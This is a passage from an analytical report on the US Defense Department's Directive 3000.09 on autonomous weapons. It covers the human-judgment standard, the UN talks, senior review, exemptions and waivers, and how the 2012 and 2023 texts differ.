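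Just Security calls "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous, and this seems right for the phrase itself, since "meaningful" is no easier to measure than "appropriate". But the two standards differ in practice. An investigator can learn something about control from the hardware, such as whether an operator could have stopped the weapon, while judgment happens in someone's head. Supporters of "meaningful human control" also use the phrase to identify weapons they want to prohibit. Human Rights Watch would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, a rule that doesn't depend on how "meaningful" is defined, and regulate the rest.

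The group also criticized the Pentagon for deleting the word "control" in several places in 2023. An unnamed official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. One deleted phrase referred to loss of control "to unauthorized parties", meaning hijacking. The 2023 text still requires protection against interference with a weapon by unauthorized parties, so this particular deletion seems to have changed the wording more than the protection.

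At the UN, the expert group's drafts combined the rival terms "control" and "judgment". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 version included a ban on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The group's December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), reversed the order to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes how, early in 2026, the chair moved the idea from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons.

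The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but the meaning of the text remained disputed. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing session, Türkiye said for the record that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the same text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

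Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). But the talks require consensus, so the majority could not impose one. In November the treaty's members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

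### Can anyone breach a flexible standard?

Critics argue that a standard with no stated minimum cannot be breached. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the UN talks, responded to the white paper during the session at which the US submitted it. Its *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 10* objected that the US assumes its weapons will do what a commander wants, even without human control over targeting or attack. If setting a weapon's parameters in advance counts as judgment, almost any weapon with adjustable parameters would seem to meet the standard.

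The US government's main reply is that a fixed rule would give bad results. Requiring a person to approve every shot would forbid the Phalanx's automatic mode, and an operator who pressed the button carelessly would still meet a rule that only asked for manual control. The white paper adds that technical standards go out of date quickly, and that a weapon too indiscriminate to build today might, with later technology, put fewer civilians at risk than the alternatives.

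These are good arguments against some rules, but not against most of what the critics propose. Human Rights Watch accepted that an exception for local defense against materiel "may be legitimate", and a ban on targeting people would still allow the Phalanx to shoot at missiles. The "nominal human input" clause shows that a rule about control can also cover an operator who merely presses a button. The white paper's harder cases are the HARM, an anti-radar missile, and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which sense categories of target and guide themselves to them. A rule that the user must know each individual target could prohibit some established uses of both.

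Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, supports the claim that context matters, though perhaps not the conclusion the Pentagon draws from it. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat among civilians. In 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement, so he authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but that a person should still make the decision. His own mistake counts somewhat against this argument, because it shows that human judgment doesn't guarantee a good result.

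If he is right about the domains, though, the Pentagon could set a different minimum for each. It might, for example, allow automatic fire at incoming missiles but require a person to approve every target in a town. The white paper's objection to a single level for every context does not rule out setting different levels for different contexts. The directive sets no levels, and NOTUS found that a Senate bill reusing its phrase does not specify what the judgment would look like either.

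Some weapons would fail the requirement on any sensible reading, such as one that launched itself when nobody had decided when, where or how to use force, or one that its operators had no way to confine to an area. The critics therefore overstate the point if they mean that no conceivable weapon could fail. But there is a very wide range between those cases and human approval of every shot, and the published text does not specify where in that range a weapon becomes unacceptable.

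### An attack on targets nobody has seen

The drone in the earlier example searches 100 square kilometers for 40 minutes and strikes any vehicle of one type. Its commander might have good reason to think the enemy keeps such vehicles in the area but not have seen one.

The US government considers that this kind of attack can be lawful. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) says that even when a weapon selects targets the commander did not know of at activation, the commander must attack only military objectives. One way is to send the weapon against an area that is itself a military objective, such as a headquarters complex. An area of 100 square kilometers will hardly ever qualify, so this commander would instead have to intend to hit only military vehicles and use a weapon reliable enough to pick them out.

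The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive compared with the military advantage. In 2020, the United States listed factors a commander should consider, including which civilians will be in the area during the search, how well the weapon performs and how many real targets it is likely to encounter. The commander must also take feasible precautions, such as warnings, monitoring or a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism.

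The risk to civilians depends heavily on the area, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the drone recognizes every enemy vehicle but also mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for the target type. In open country with five enemy vehicles and ten civilian ones, about one in fifty of the vehicles it identifies as targets would be civilian. On the edge of a town with five enemy vehicles and 200 civilian ones, the share would be two in seven. A commander could reasonably approve the first attack and ought to refuse the second, even though the drone and its limits are the same in both places. This favors a standard that varies with context. A commander who knows neither the error rate nor roughly how much traffic to expect is also guessing, whatever limits he sets.

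The American papers mostly illustrate the point with easier cases, such as anti-tank mines laid in a mountain pass or a system that shoots down incoming projectiles. Few civilian objects look like an incoming rocket. Vehicles are harder to tell apart, and a crew may be trying to surrender. The 2019 paper suggests that a weapon that autonomously targets enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire. That may well be true, but minefields and artillery fire are both rather indiscriminate.

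A rule requiring approval of each target would forbid the attack outright. It is less clear whether a requirement for "meaningful human control" would. The commander knows neither the specific target nor the precise time and place of the strike, which fits Article 36's description exactly. But the limits on area, duration and vehicle type are also forms of control, and supporters of the phrase could disagree about whether they are enough. A ban on targeting people might not settle the question either. According to Edwards' report, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "by design or in practice", which could cover vehicles with crews. A narrower ban might treat the vehicles as materiel.

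The commander would probably comply with the directive if the drone was approved for this kind of mission and he had set limits, considered the civilians and followed the rules of engagement. The breach most likely to be provable is failing in the duty to use the drone consistently with its testing and approval, for example by sending it over a town when the Pentagon had tested and approved it only for open desert. Proving that would require the test report, the approval and the mission order.

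## Senior review, exemption records and waivers

The drone that searches for any vehicle of one type needs both rounds of senior review, as well as the Pentagon's ordinary approvals for buying weapons. Section 4 of the 2023 directive describes these reviews.

### Two reviews, four officials

Both reviews require approval from three officials, any one of whom can stop a weapon. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, take part in both. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining weapons, before fielding. The directive's flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system" for a weapon that fails, and the directive provides no tie-break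 or appeal.

For the largest programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to detailed engineering. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the phase when engineers mature the technology and reduce its risks. A service can therefore research an autonomous weapon, build prototypes and fly them on a test range before it asks for approval. This is reasonable up to a point, since officials need a design to review, but by then the service has spent money on the weapon and will want to keep it.

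A weapon "to be developed and then fielded by DoD" needs both reviews. This seems to mean that if a company developed a drone at its own expense and the Pentagon bought it complete, the drone would need only the fielding review.

The fielding review applies however the Pentagon acquired the weapon. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as operational use, but using a prototype in a real operation does. This distinction may become harder to apply. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) called for "continuous field experimentation", with AI in operators' hands and feedback within days. If a deployed unit tested the search drone near enemy forces, its commander might call that an experiment. The better reading is that a weapon is in operational use once it may attack real targets, but the glossary does not state this explicitly.

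### What the officials check

The officials must verify seven things at each review.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it, given how the military plans to use the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, tactics and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to the intended limits, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
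| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of it | No separate item |
| Failure and interference | The design addresses safety, tampering and cyberattack | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
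| Training and doctrine | No separate item | Both are adequate, and operators and commanders use them |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI, if the weapon has any | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

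The development review mostly deals with designs and plans, and the fielding review with results. But only the development list includes the limits on time and area and the risk to non-targets. Scharre called the item on non-targets an important addition in 2023, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. Before fielding, officials might well cover both subjects under the items on testing or law, but no item requires them to confirm that a finished drone mistakes civilian trucks for targets as rarely as its designers promised. The gap is wider for a drone bought complete, because it might never have gone through the development review.

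The Department of Defense's 2012 text required officials to "ensure" five items before development and six before fielding, none of them about AI. The 2023 text uses "verify" instead, which is probably a more accurate word for what three very senior people can do, which is check that others have done the work.

### Modified weapons

If a modified version of an approved weapon differs so substantially that the earlier approval doesn't cover it, officials must review it before development and again before fielding. The difference may be in the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets, or in the countermeasures the Pentagon expects an enemy to use. Adding artillery pieces to the search drone's target list would probably require a new review, and so would moving the drone from open desert to towns. A fix that stopped it from drifting out of its search area probably would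 not.

Software updates make this test hard to apply. A service might retrain the drone's recognition software every few weeks, and each new version would be a changed algorithm. The officials would need a great deal of time to review every version, but if they reviewed none, the military could end up with a very different drone from the one they approved. The directive does not specify who decides whether a change is substantial, or how to treat many small changes that add up to a large one. The need for a new review also depends heavily on how broadly the officials worded the original approval.

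Updates may become more frequent. The January 2026 strategy memorandum requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Many of those models will never be part of a weapon, and the memorandum does not mention senior review. But if a weapon did depend on one, the question of whether a new version needed review could come up several times a year.

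### The working group

The 2012 directive did not specify where to submit a weapon for review or whom to ask whether it needed one. According to Kahn, some leaders in the department saw the process as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems. Since 2023, requests have gone to the under secretary for policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Michael Horowitz was the director in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

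The 2023 text also set up the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which supports the approving officials during both reviews. The group advises military services, Special Operations Command and defense agencies, when they ask, on whether a weapon needs review and what problems the reviewers might raise. The under secretary for policy assigns its chair and approves its charter. The other members represent the other two under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational test and evaluation, and several parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's legal counsel.

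Scharre points out that the group only advises. The military services have no seats on it, which gives it some distance from the people who want the weapon. But it advises on whether a weapon needs review only when asked. A program office that has wrongly concluded that its drone is exempt has little reason to ask, and the directive does not assign the group to look for such cases.

### How officials record an exemption

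Human Rights Watch asked in 2023 for more clarity about who determines whether a weapon needs review. The directive partly answers this by requiring the services and agencies to submit any weapon that needs approval, so in practice the organization that wants the weapon first decides whether it needs review. Since ordinary homing missiles are exempt as semi-autonomous, officials probably make that decision far more often than they hold a senior review.

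Under paragraph 2.2.b, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that the Pentagon's acquisition guidance requires officials to document why a weapon's intended use exempts it from senior review. Officials "should" do so before formal development and again before fielding, whichever purchasing route they use.

According to Scharre, the 2012 text did not require anyone to consider, at any point in the acquisition process, whether a weapon needed review. He describes the new record as a box to check, which should help prevent weapons that need review from being missed. The record is an improvement because an internal auditor could later see that officials had called a weapon exempt and compare their reasons with how units used it. But the directive does not specify how much reasoning the record must contain, who signs it or whether the working group sees it.

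How much reasoning a record gives matters most for weapons that can do more than the Pentagon intends. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600 attack drone could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link, but an operator largely piloted them until the final dive. That is a fairly easy case, and a short note that the operator selects the target would be enough. For a drone that could also find and attack targets on its own, a useful record would explain what prevents it from doing so, such as locked software or only an order.

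Paragraph 2.2.b covers only the four exempt categories. A program office may instead decide that its targeting software is not a weapon system, or that an earlier approval already covers its modified drone. Either decision also avoids senior review, and the directive does not require a record of it.

### Waivers and the legal review

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c" in cases of "urgent military need". "This section" is section 4, which contains both lists of checks, and Paragraph 1.2.c requires the approvals. Scharre calls the clause an escape from the approval process entirely.

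A weapon with a waiver must still meet the directive's other standards, including the design standard on human judgment, the testing rules in section 3 and the duty to follow the law of war. The waiver removes the requirement that senior officials confirm that the weapon meets those standards.

The 2012 clause allowed the Deputy Secretary to waive the review requirements "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 clause has no such exception and covers every requirement in section 4, including the verification that lawyers have completed their review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that both versions let the Deputy Secretary waive "most aspects" of the review, but that was true only of the 2012 version.

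Even if section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c are waived, paragraph 2.9.c still requires the services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to ensure that lawyers review the intended purchase or modification of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. But senior officials outside the service no longer have to confirm, before the weapon goes into use, that this review is complete.

The waiver may also leave the Pentagon's general counsel less informed. Under the directive, the general counsel coordinates on the legality of weapons that the services submit for senior review, and a service might never submit a weapon that has a waiver. The office's charter (Department of Defense, 2013) still gives it a more general duty to guide and coordinate legal reviews of weapons, but that duty helps less if nobody tells the general counsel about the weapon in time.

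The drafters may have dropped the exception because they thought paragraph 2.9.c made it redundant, but the 2012 text included both the exception and a separate duty to conduct legal reviews. An official in a hurry could now argue that the drafters removed the exception for a reason. The plain words of 2.9.c make that argument weak, but the 2012 text ruled it out.

Scharre noticed a different change to the clause. In 2012, the policy under secretary, the acquisition under secretary "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could request a waiver. The 2023 text replaces "and" with "or", so any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can now ask alone. In an urgent case, an under secretary could therefore ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the need for approval from a colleague who had refused to give it.

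The directive does not define urgency. It already exempts from senior review the weapons most obviously needed in an emergency, operator-supervised ones that defend crewed ships or bases against incoming missiles. Waivers are therefore likely to matter most for offensive weapons and for weapons that select people as targets. Those can be urgently needed too, for example if an enemy has learned to jam every drone that needs an operator. But the waiver clause does not require the Deputy Secretary to set an end date, limit the waiver to one conflict, give written reasons or notify anyone, although Congress has separately required notice of waivers.

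Without such notice, outsiders have struggled to interpret even direct answers. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had "been required to undergo" senior review. The outlet pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that any that had met them had received waivers.

There may now be another way to get a waiver. The January 2026 strategy memorandum ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to establish a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Senior review is such a requirement as far as the directive goes, and the memorandum lists testing, certification and other policies that slow fielding among the obstacles to remove. But it does not mention Directive 3000.09, which gives the waiver power to the Deputy Secretary. A specific rule would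 normally prevail over a general one, though the Secretary of Defense, who signed the memorandum, outranks the Deputy and could decide either way. If the board does have this power, the under secretary, who must approve weapons before development, also runs a body that can waive that approval.

### The search drone's path

Suppose the Army wants the search drone. Its program office reads the glossary, perhaps asks the working group for advice, and concludes that the drone needs senior review. Engineers build prototypes while lawyers prepare the preliminary legal review, and the office then sends its request to the under secretary for policy.

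At the development review, the officials might ask how the drone will detect that it has reached the edge of its 100-square-kilometer area if the enemy jams its navigation. They might also ask what it does after 40 minutes without finding a target, and how its designers plan to keep it from attacking civilian trucks. Most of the answers will be designs and plans.

If the officials approve, the drone goes into development, probably under a manager whose post is newer than the 2023 directive. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) put one manager in charge of the Pentagon's smaller drones, except for existing major programs. The manager makes the main acquisition decisions, oversees operational testing and can halt fielding where the law allows. The manager also has the authority to decide what information about these drones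 to classify.

The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, so the senior review requirement stands. But it puts three of the four officials who review autonomous weapons in an awkward position. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for research and for acquisition would help direct the drone program as members of a new executive board that guides its manager. The Deputy Secretary, who can waive their approval, would chair the board. The memorandum does not name the fourth reviewer, the under secretary for policy, as a member.

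The officials should have test results by the fielding review. If the drone had attacked mock ambulances during trials, they would need evidence that engineers could correct it quickly and proof that crews understood its limits. After approval, the Army would have to monitor the drone in use and submit it for another review if it changed substantially.

The table shows what records this path would leave. The directive rarely specifies who keeps them, so the third column is partly inference.

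| Step | Record | Likely holder | What outsiders might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and prototypes | Designs and trial results | The Army and the manufacturer | That the drone exists, if someone advertises or demonstrates it |
| Decision that it needs review | Any advice from the working group | The program office and the working group | Nothing |
| Preliminary legal review | The lawyers' findings | Army lawyers and the general counsel's office | Nothing |
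| Development review | The request and the three officials' decision | The policy under secretary's office | Nothing directly, though a development contract would be a hint |
| Development and testing | Test plans and reports | The Army, the drone manager and the Pentagon's test offices | Perhaps that tests took place |
| Final legal review | The lawyers' findings | Army lawyers and the general counsel's office | Nothing |
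| Fielding review | A new request and decision | The policy under secretary's office | Nothing directly, though units might appear with the drone |
| Use and later changes | Mission logs, monitoring data and any new requests | Units, the program office and the policy under secretary's office | Perhaps film of a strike |

*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 5 November memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about weapons that shoot down drones. Under the memorandum, military organizations must send their completed legal reviews to the Pentagon general counsel's office through the legal adviser of a joint counter-drone task force. An earlier version named a deputy general counsel as the recipient and provided for that lawyer to help coordinate a fielding review, but the corrected copy dropped both provisions. The order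 would not cover the search drone, because that drone attacks vehicles.

The same memorandum requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Others may hold this record against an official who refuses a request. Directive 3000.09 does not require a comparable record from an official who waives a senior review.

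The Army could also avoid the two reviews by stating that reconnaissance would pick out particular vehicles before every launch, which could make the drone semi-autonomous and exempt. The program office would then have to record that judgment, if the acquisition guidance follows paragraph 2.2.b. With a war under way, the vice chairman could instead ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. The Army would still have to complete the testing and the legal review, but the senior officials would not have to check either one. Someone who saw the drone at the front could not tell whether the Pentagon had approved it, exempted it or waived the reviews.

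### A review by insiders

Everyone with a formal role in senior review works for the federal government. The approvers are three civilian officials and a general or admiral. All members of the working group must be full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, or service members on active duty. This excludes contractors who could profit from an approval, but also independent engineers and academic lawyers. The membership rule closely follows the wording of an exemption in the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so the working group probably doesn't have to hold open meetings or make its papers available, as the act generally requires of government advisory groups with outside members.

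The Pentagon's internal reviewers can be demanding. Its testers, lawyers and policy officials have different priorities, and they can see target-selection logic and test failures that the Pentagon probably wouldn't show an outside panel. But they all answer to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, who also set the pace of the drone program.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 calls for an annual review of the updated directive, but that review covers the policy, not the weapons approved under it. The 2023 text requires technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", meaning insiders. It does not require the Pentagon to publish the result of any senior review, or even a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers.

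## What outsiders have done with the published text

Outsiders can't see what the Pentagon decides under Directive 3000.09, so they have mostly focused on its wording. About a week after Ashton Carter signed the first version in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists was publicly quoting its definitions. After the 2023 version came out, critics could compare two texts, and in 2026 some of them tried to influence a third before the Pentagon had released anything. Congress and American diplomats have also used the directive as a reference.

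### Comparing the 2012 and 2023 texts

Scharre published his commentary on 6 February 2023, twelve days after the new version took effect. He discussed only the changes he thought most significant, but he linked to a side-by-side table that lists differences in definitions, exemptions, testing and approval. Both versions of the directive are public, so anyone can check the changes he didn't discuss.

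| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person | None |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of a target "for engagement" | Unclear |
| Armed drones that lose communications | Must not attack targets that nobody selected | No specific rule | Somewhat looser |
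| Automatic defense of bases and crewed craft | Exempt from senior review, but a craft's weapon must be on board | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere on a network | Looser |
| Automatic defense of uncrewed craft | Not exempt | Exempt if an operator supervises and the targets are materiel | Looser |
| New operating states after operational testing | Always need testing | Need testing as the Pentagon's test director directs | More flexible |
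| AI | Not mentioned | Must follow the Pentagon's AI principles and strategy | Stricter |
| Systems that are not weapons | No express exclusion | Expressly excluded | Mostly clarification |
| Military approver | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman | One level lower |

The 2023 text drops the word "human", but this does not change the meaning because the 2012 and 2023 glossaries both define an operator as a person. The 2023 text also replaces "shall" with "will" throughout. When Human Rights Watch asked about this, an official said the change only followed the Pentagon's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall".

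The new definition of target selection may matter more, though neither Scharre nor Human Rights Watch commented on it. Under the 2012 wording, selecting a target meant deciding to attack it. If an operator named a man and a drone then recognized his face, the operator had clearly selected the target. The 2023 wording defines selection in terms of "identification", which the glossary also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do itself. The drafters probably meant no change, but the older definition was clearer.

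The 2023 text broadened the exemptions from senior review. It lets an operator supervise a defensive weapon over a network from somewhere else. Scharre explains that the 2012 text kept people next to the weapon so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. That condition is explicit only for ships, vehicles and aircraft, which had to carry the weapon on board. For bases it is Scharre's interpretation, though he led the group that drafted the policy.

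Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* concluded from this that the weapon could still fire if the network failed and no supervisor was on site, which might save lives in a missile attack or kill people in a malfunction. The directive doesn't clearly allow that. Operators must be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon even during a failure, and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. So a gun that nobody could stop once its link went down arguably wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

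The AI provisions are the clearest addition. According to Scharre, it was unclear before 2023 how the directive related to the AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The new text reprints all five, including commitments to reduce unintended bias and to give each AI capability "explicit, well-defined uses". It also requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data.

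Other testing rules became more flexible. The 2012 text required a regression test, which checks that a software change hasn't broken something that used to work, and further tests of every new operating state. The 2023 text still requires software tests but doesn't specify the method, and it leaves tests of new states to the Pentagon's test director. Outsiders therefore have a less definite rule to quote, but Scharre welcomed the flexibility on methods because the technology moves fast.

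The comparison also shows small mistakes by the commentators. In one note, Scharre names the vice chairman as an approver under the 2012 text, which names the chairman. Human Rights Watch says the local defense exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, but it covers operator-supervised autonomous ones. Neither mistake affects the commentator's main argument, but a reader could not have caught them without the original texts.

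### The missing rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones, to be designed so that, if communications with their operators failed or deteriorated, they would not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 text does not contain this rule. It only lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, as the 2012 text did. Neither Scharre nor Human Rights Watch mentioned the deletion.

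Just Security describes two weapons from the war in Ukraine that the 2012 rule for semi-autonomous weapons would have treated differently. In June 2025, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small drones that could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal. Their operators had selected the targets on screen, so a similar American drone could have satisfied the rule. Russia's V2U can work where jamming makes radio control impossible, according to Ukrainian intelligence, and it can reportedly select targets by itself. An American drone that selected its own targets when jammed would have broken the rule, and the Pentagon would have had to send it to senior review as an autonomous weapon.

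The drafters may have thought the rule was redundant. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which the Pentagon intends it to be autonomous. A drone designed to hunt for targets on its own when jammed would have such a mode, so it would still need review.

The old rule covered design as well as intention. If a drone's software started choosing targets when the link dropped, a design that failed to prevent this breached a specific requirement of the 2012 text, even if nobody had planned for the drone to attack by itself. Under the 2023 text, a critic would have to rely on general duties, such as the duty to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". An engineer with a captured or exported drone could have tested it against the old rule by cutting the link and watching what it did, without knowing anything about the Pentagon's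 intentions. The deletion probably made little difference to well-designed weapons, but it removed one of the few requirements that outsiders might have been able to check.

### Three readings of the changes

Pentagon officials played down the changes. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, Horowitz called the updated directive "not a major policy change" and said the department's ten-year deadline for reissuing directives had determined the timing. In the Pentagon's own article, Garamone attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department and the security environment. Both accounts can be true, since the deadline may explain when the directive was updated and the other reasons may explain what changed in it.

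Some experts thought the new version would help weapons get through review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers", who would now know what they had to do to get approval. Scharre told the same outlet that the revision added the mechanics for carrying out reviews, which the 2012 text lacked.

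Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response, objecting less to the changes than to what the Pentagon had left alone. The directive still banned no weapons, left police and border agencies without a policy on autonomous ones, and did nothing to stop the spread of these weapons, since foreign sales go through existing export procedures. The 2012 text has practically the same clause on sales. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, the group's partner, went further in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, arguing that the directive could facilitate the development of these weapons when it should control it.

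Human Rights Watch feared that the new definition of "unintended engagement" covered only force aimed at the wrong target, not other unintended harm such as damage to civilian infrastructure. An official replied that the Pentagon had wanted to broaden the term. Each side had a different case in mind. The new wording adds attacks on the wrong target that cause no damage, but the old wording more easily covers a strike that destroys its proper target and also wrecks a water main. Both versions include unacceptable collateral damage, though, so the group's concern seems somewhat overstated.

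The three readings are mostly compatible. The Pentagon could clarify a procedure and make it easier to use without satisfying people who want some of these weapons banned. An easier procedure may also improve oversight, because program offices that know where to send a weapon have less excuse for not sending it. The main disagreement is about whether the reviews are strict. If they are, more reviews are good. Otherwise, the revision mainly made approval easier to get. Neither text contains the evidence to settle this.

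### The June 2026 memorandum

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. In the memorandum's one sentence on Directive 3000.09, the White House gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and required annual reviews after that to keep up with AI. The update had to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and keeps it subject to the chain of command, and had to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy.

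That general policy directs agencies to adopt AI faster by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test it rigorously and make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum does not mention human judgment or senior review, and it does not require the Pentagon to publish the update. Judging by the wording alone, the Pentagon could comply either by editing the directive lightly or by removing much of the approval process.

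The memorandum's controllability requirement could be stricter than the present directive. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Operators have no obvious way to do either with an AI-guided drone that searches for targets without a radio link. The Pentagon might answer that limits set before launch are enough, or that engineers can correct the software between missions. Still, a presidential order now requires AI to be controllable, after the Pentagon deleted several references to "control" from the directive in 2023.

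Early commentary expected looser rules. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI. The current text of Directive 3000.09 does date from the Biden administration, but the double approval and the human-judgment standard date from 2012. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that the update might relax the standard for non-lethal or lower-risk uses while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements" for lethal weapons, but the directive has no such requirements.

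Others used the 90 days to propose changes. Just Security published suggestions on target groups and software on 24 July, about six weeks before the deadline. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* went further and proposed treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 text expressly excludes systems that are not weapons, which is one reason much targeting software falls outside the rules. The CSIS proposal would bring much of that software under the rules, and the Pentagon would then have to work out which updates to it needed the approval of three senior officials.

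Horowitz was fairly relaxed about the rewrite, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliable weapons. He also said Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions about force into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology could make any policy on AI outdated within six months. That supports the annual reviews, although a rule that changes every year is harder for outsiders to follow.

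### Senator Gallego's questions

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, made the most detailed public objection. In a letter dated 12 June 2026, he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June (Gallego, 2026). He sent a copy to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

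Gallego argued that hastily fielded weapons could kill American or allied troops, or civilians in the countries hosting those troops. After such an incident, a host country might restrict American bases or overflights. An enemy that understood this could manipulate a weapon into attacking the wrong people to drive the Americans out. This argument is harder for the Pentagon to dismiss than a general objection to autonomous weapons, because it depends only on the military's own interest in keeping its bases.

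The questions followed from that. Gallego asked:

1. how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations
2. whether the Pentagon had assessed enemy plans to exploit incidents in this way
3. how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of such manipulation
4. what safeguards protected civilians in host countries
5. whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often
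6. which staff dealt with harm to civilians, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any

He used the published directive to describe what a rewrite might weaken, but he slightly overstated its protections. In his letter, he credits the 2023 text with ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", but the text does not clearly guarantee that a person can call off every attack.

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported the contents of Senator Gallego's letter. About a week after he sent it, and before his deadline, NOTUS reported that he had not heard back from Hegseth's office. It is unclear whether he got an answer later.

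### No sign of a new directive

The 3 September deadline passed, and by 5 December 2026 no public report of an updated directive had appeared. Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drones and robots into use across the military (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In a one-page memo on 30 November, the project's leaders set out a timetable for the command to begin work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Neither article mentions a revised Directive 3000.09.

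That silence is only weak evidence, since a reporter writing about a new command need not mention the directive. The Pentagon may be late with an update, or it may have issued one and kept it from the public, although its website would normally list even a classified directive by number and date. In January 2023, by contrast, officials briefed reporters on the day of release, and the Pentagon's announcement linked to the full text. Federal law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress should learn of an unpublished update.

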